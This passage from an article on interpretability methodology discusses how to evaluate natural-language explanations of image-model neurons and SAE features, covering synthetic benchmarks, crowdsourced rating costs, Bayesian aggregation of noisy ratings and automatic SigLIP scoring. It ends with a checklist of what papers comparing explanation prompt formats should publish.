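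None of these tests can show how much a format helps on typical features, which may have weak activations, several meanings or no clear pattern. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same trade-off for methods that rank the importance of a model's inputs, where more realistic data makes the right answer harder to know. A format that wins on artificial features still needs a test on real ones, although failing on the artificial features, for example by hiding line breaks, does show a definite fault.

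### What human raters add

People usually judge an explanation by checking whether it fits the inputs with the strongest activations, which measures only recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The explanation "animal" fits every dog and cat among its top images, so it gets the same perfect score as "pet".

Measuring correlation over the whole dataset would expose the mistake, but someone would have to label every image. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the final version of the crowdsourcing study described earlier, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that labeling 50,000 images for a single explanation would cost about $600. They reduced the cost to $2.16 by having three raters label each of 180 carefully chosen images. In the final version, the choice of images accounts for a 13-fold saving, compared with the 30-fold saving estimated in the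 first version.

Raters simply selected the images that contained the concept. They didn't have to say whether an explanation was good, so a fluent but vague one had less chance to impress them. However, they were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, errors at that rate produce far more false positives than true ones, so the researchers combined the ratings using Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{ratings})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{ratings})} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

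Here *η* is the error rate, *β* is the prior probability that the concept is present, and *y* and *n* are the numbers of yes and no answers. With *η* at 0.23 and *β* at 0.05, two yeses and one no give only a 15% probability that the concept is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Even three yeses out of three give only 66%.

The study compared five ways of explaining neurons in two image models. The best, a simple method that fits concepts to a neuron's whole range of activations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Methods based on large language models, including MAIA, did no better than older ones. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent quality and to showing the language model only the images that activate the neuron most strongly. They suggest that such methods might do better on SAE features.

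An automatic measure using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, had only about 15% more error than the human study, and both ranked the same method first. Some of this agreement comes from the study's design, because SigLIP also helped to write the winning explanations, select the images that raters saw and set the starting probabilities for combining their answers. But in the first version of the study, the same method also won when Oikarinen and colleagues gave every image the same starting probability, so the result doesn't depend entirely on SigLIP.

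The equivalent for text would be to ask people which excerpts fit an explanation. At $2.16 per explanation, comparing two formats on 100 features would cost $432, and possibly more because reading an excerpt takes longer than looking at a picture. A sensible plan would be to score all the features automatically and have people check a random subset without knowing which format was used for each explanation.

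### What a paper should publish

Other researchers should be able to rebuild every prompt and repeat the analysis. For that, they need:

- the exact prompt for each format, including instructions and worked examples
- the delimiters, and how the software writes whitespace and special tokens
- the threshold for marking a token, and whether it depends on the feature's maximum or the excerpt's
- the sampling rule for both the explainer's excerpts and the test excerpts, including the corpus and the number drawn
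- the random seeds
- a random selection of complete prompts, exactly as the explainer received them
- every feature's score under each format, including failures
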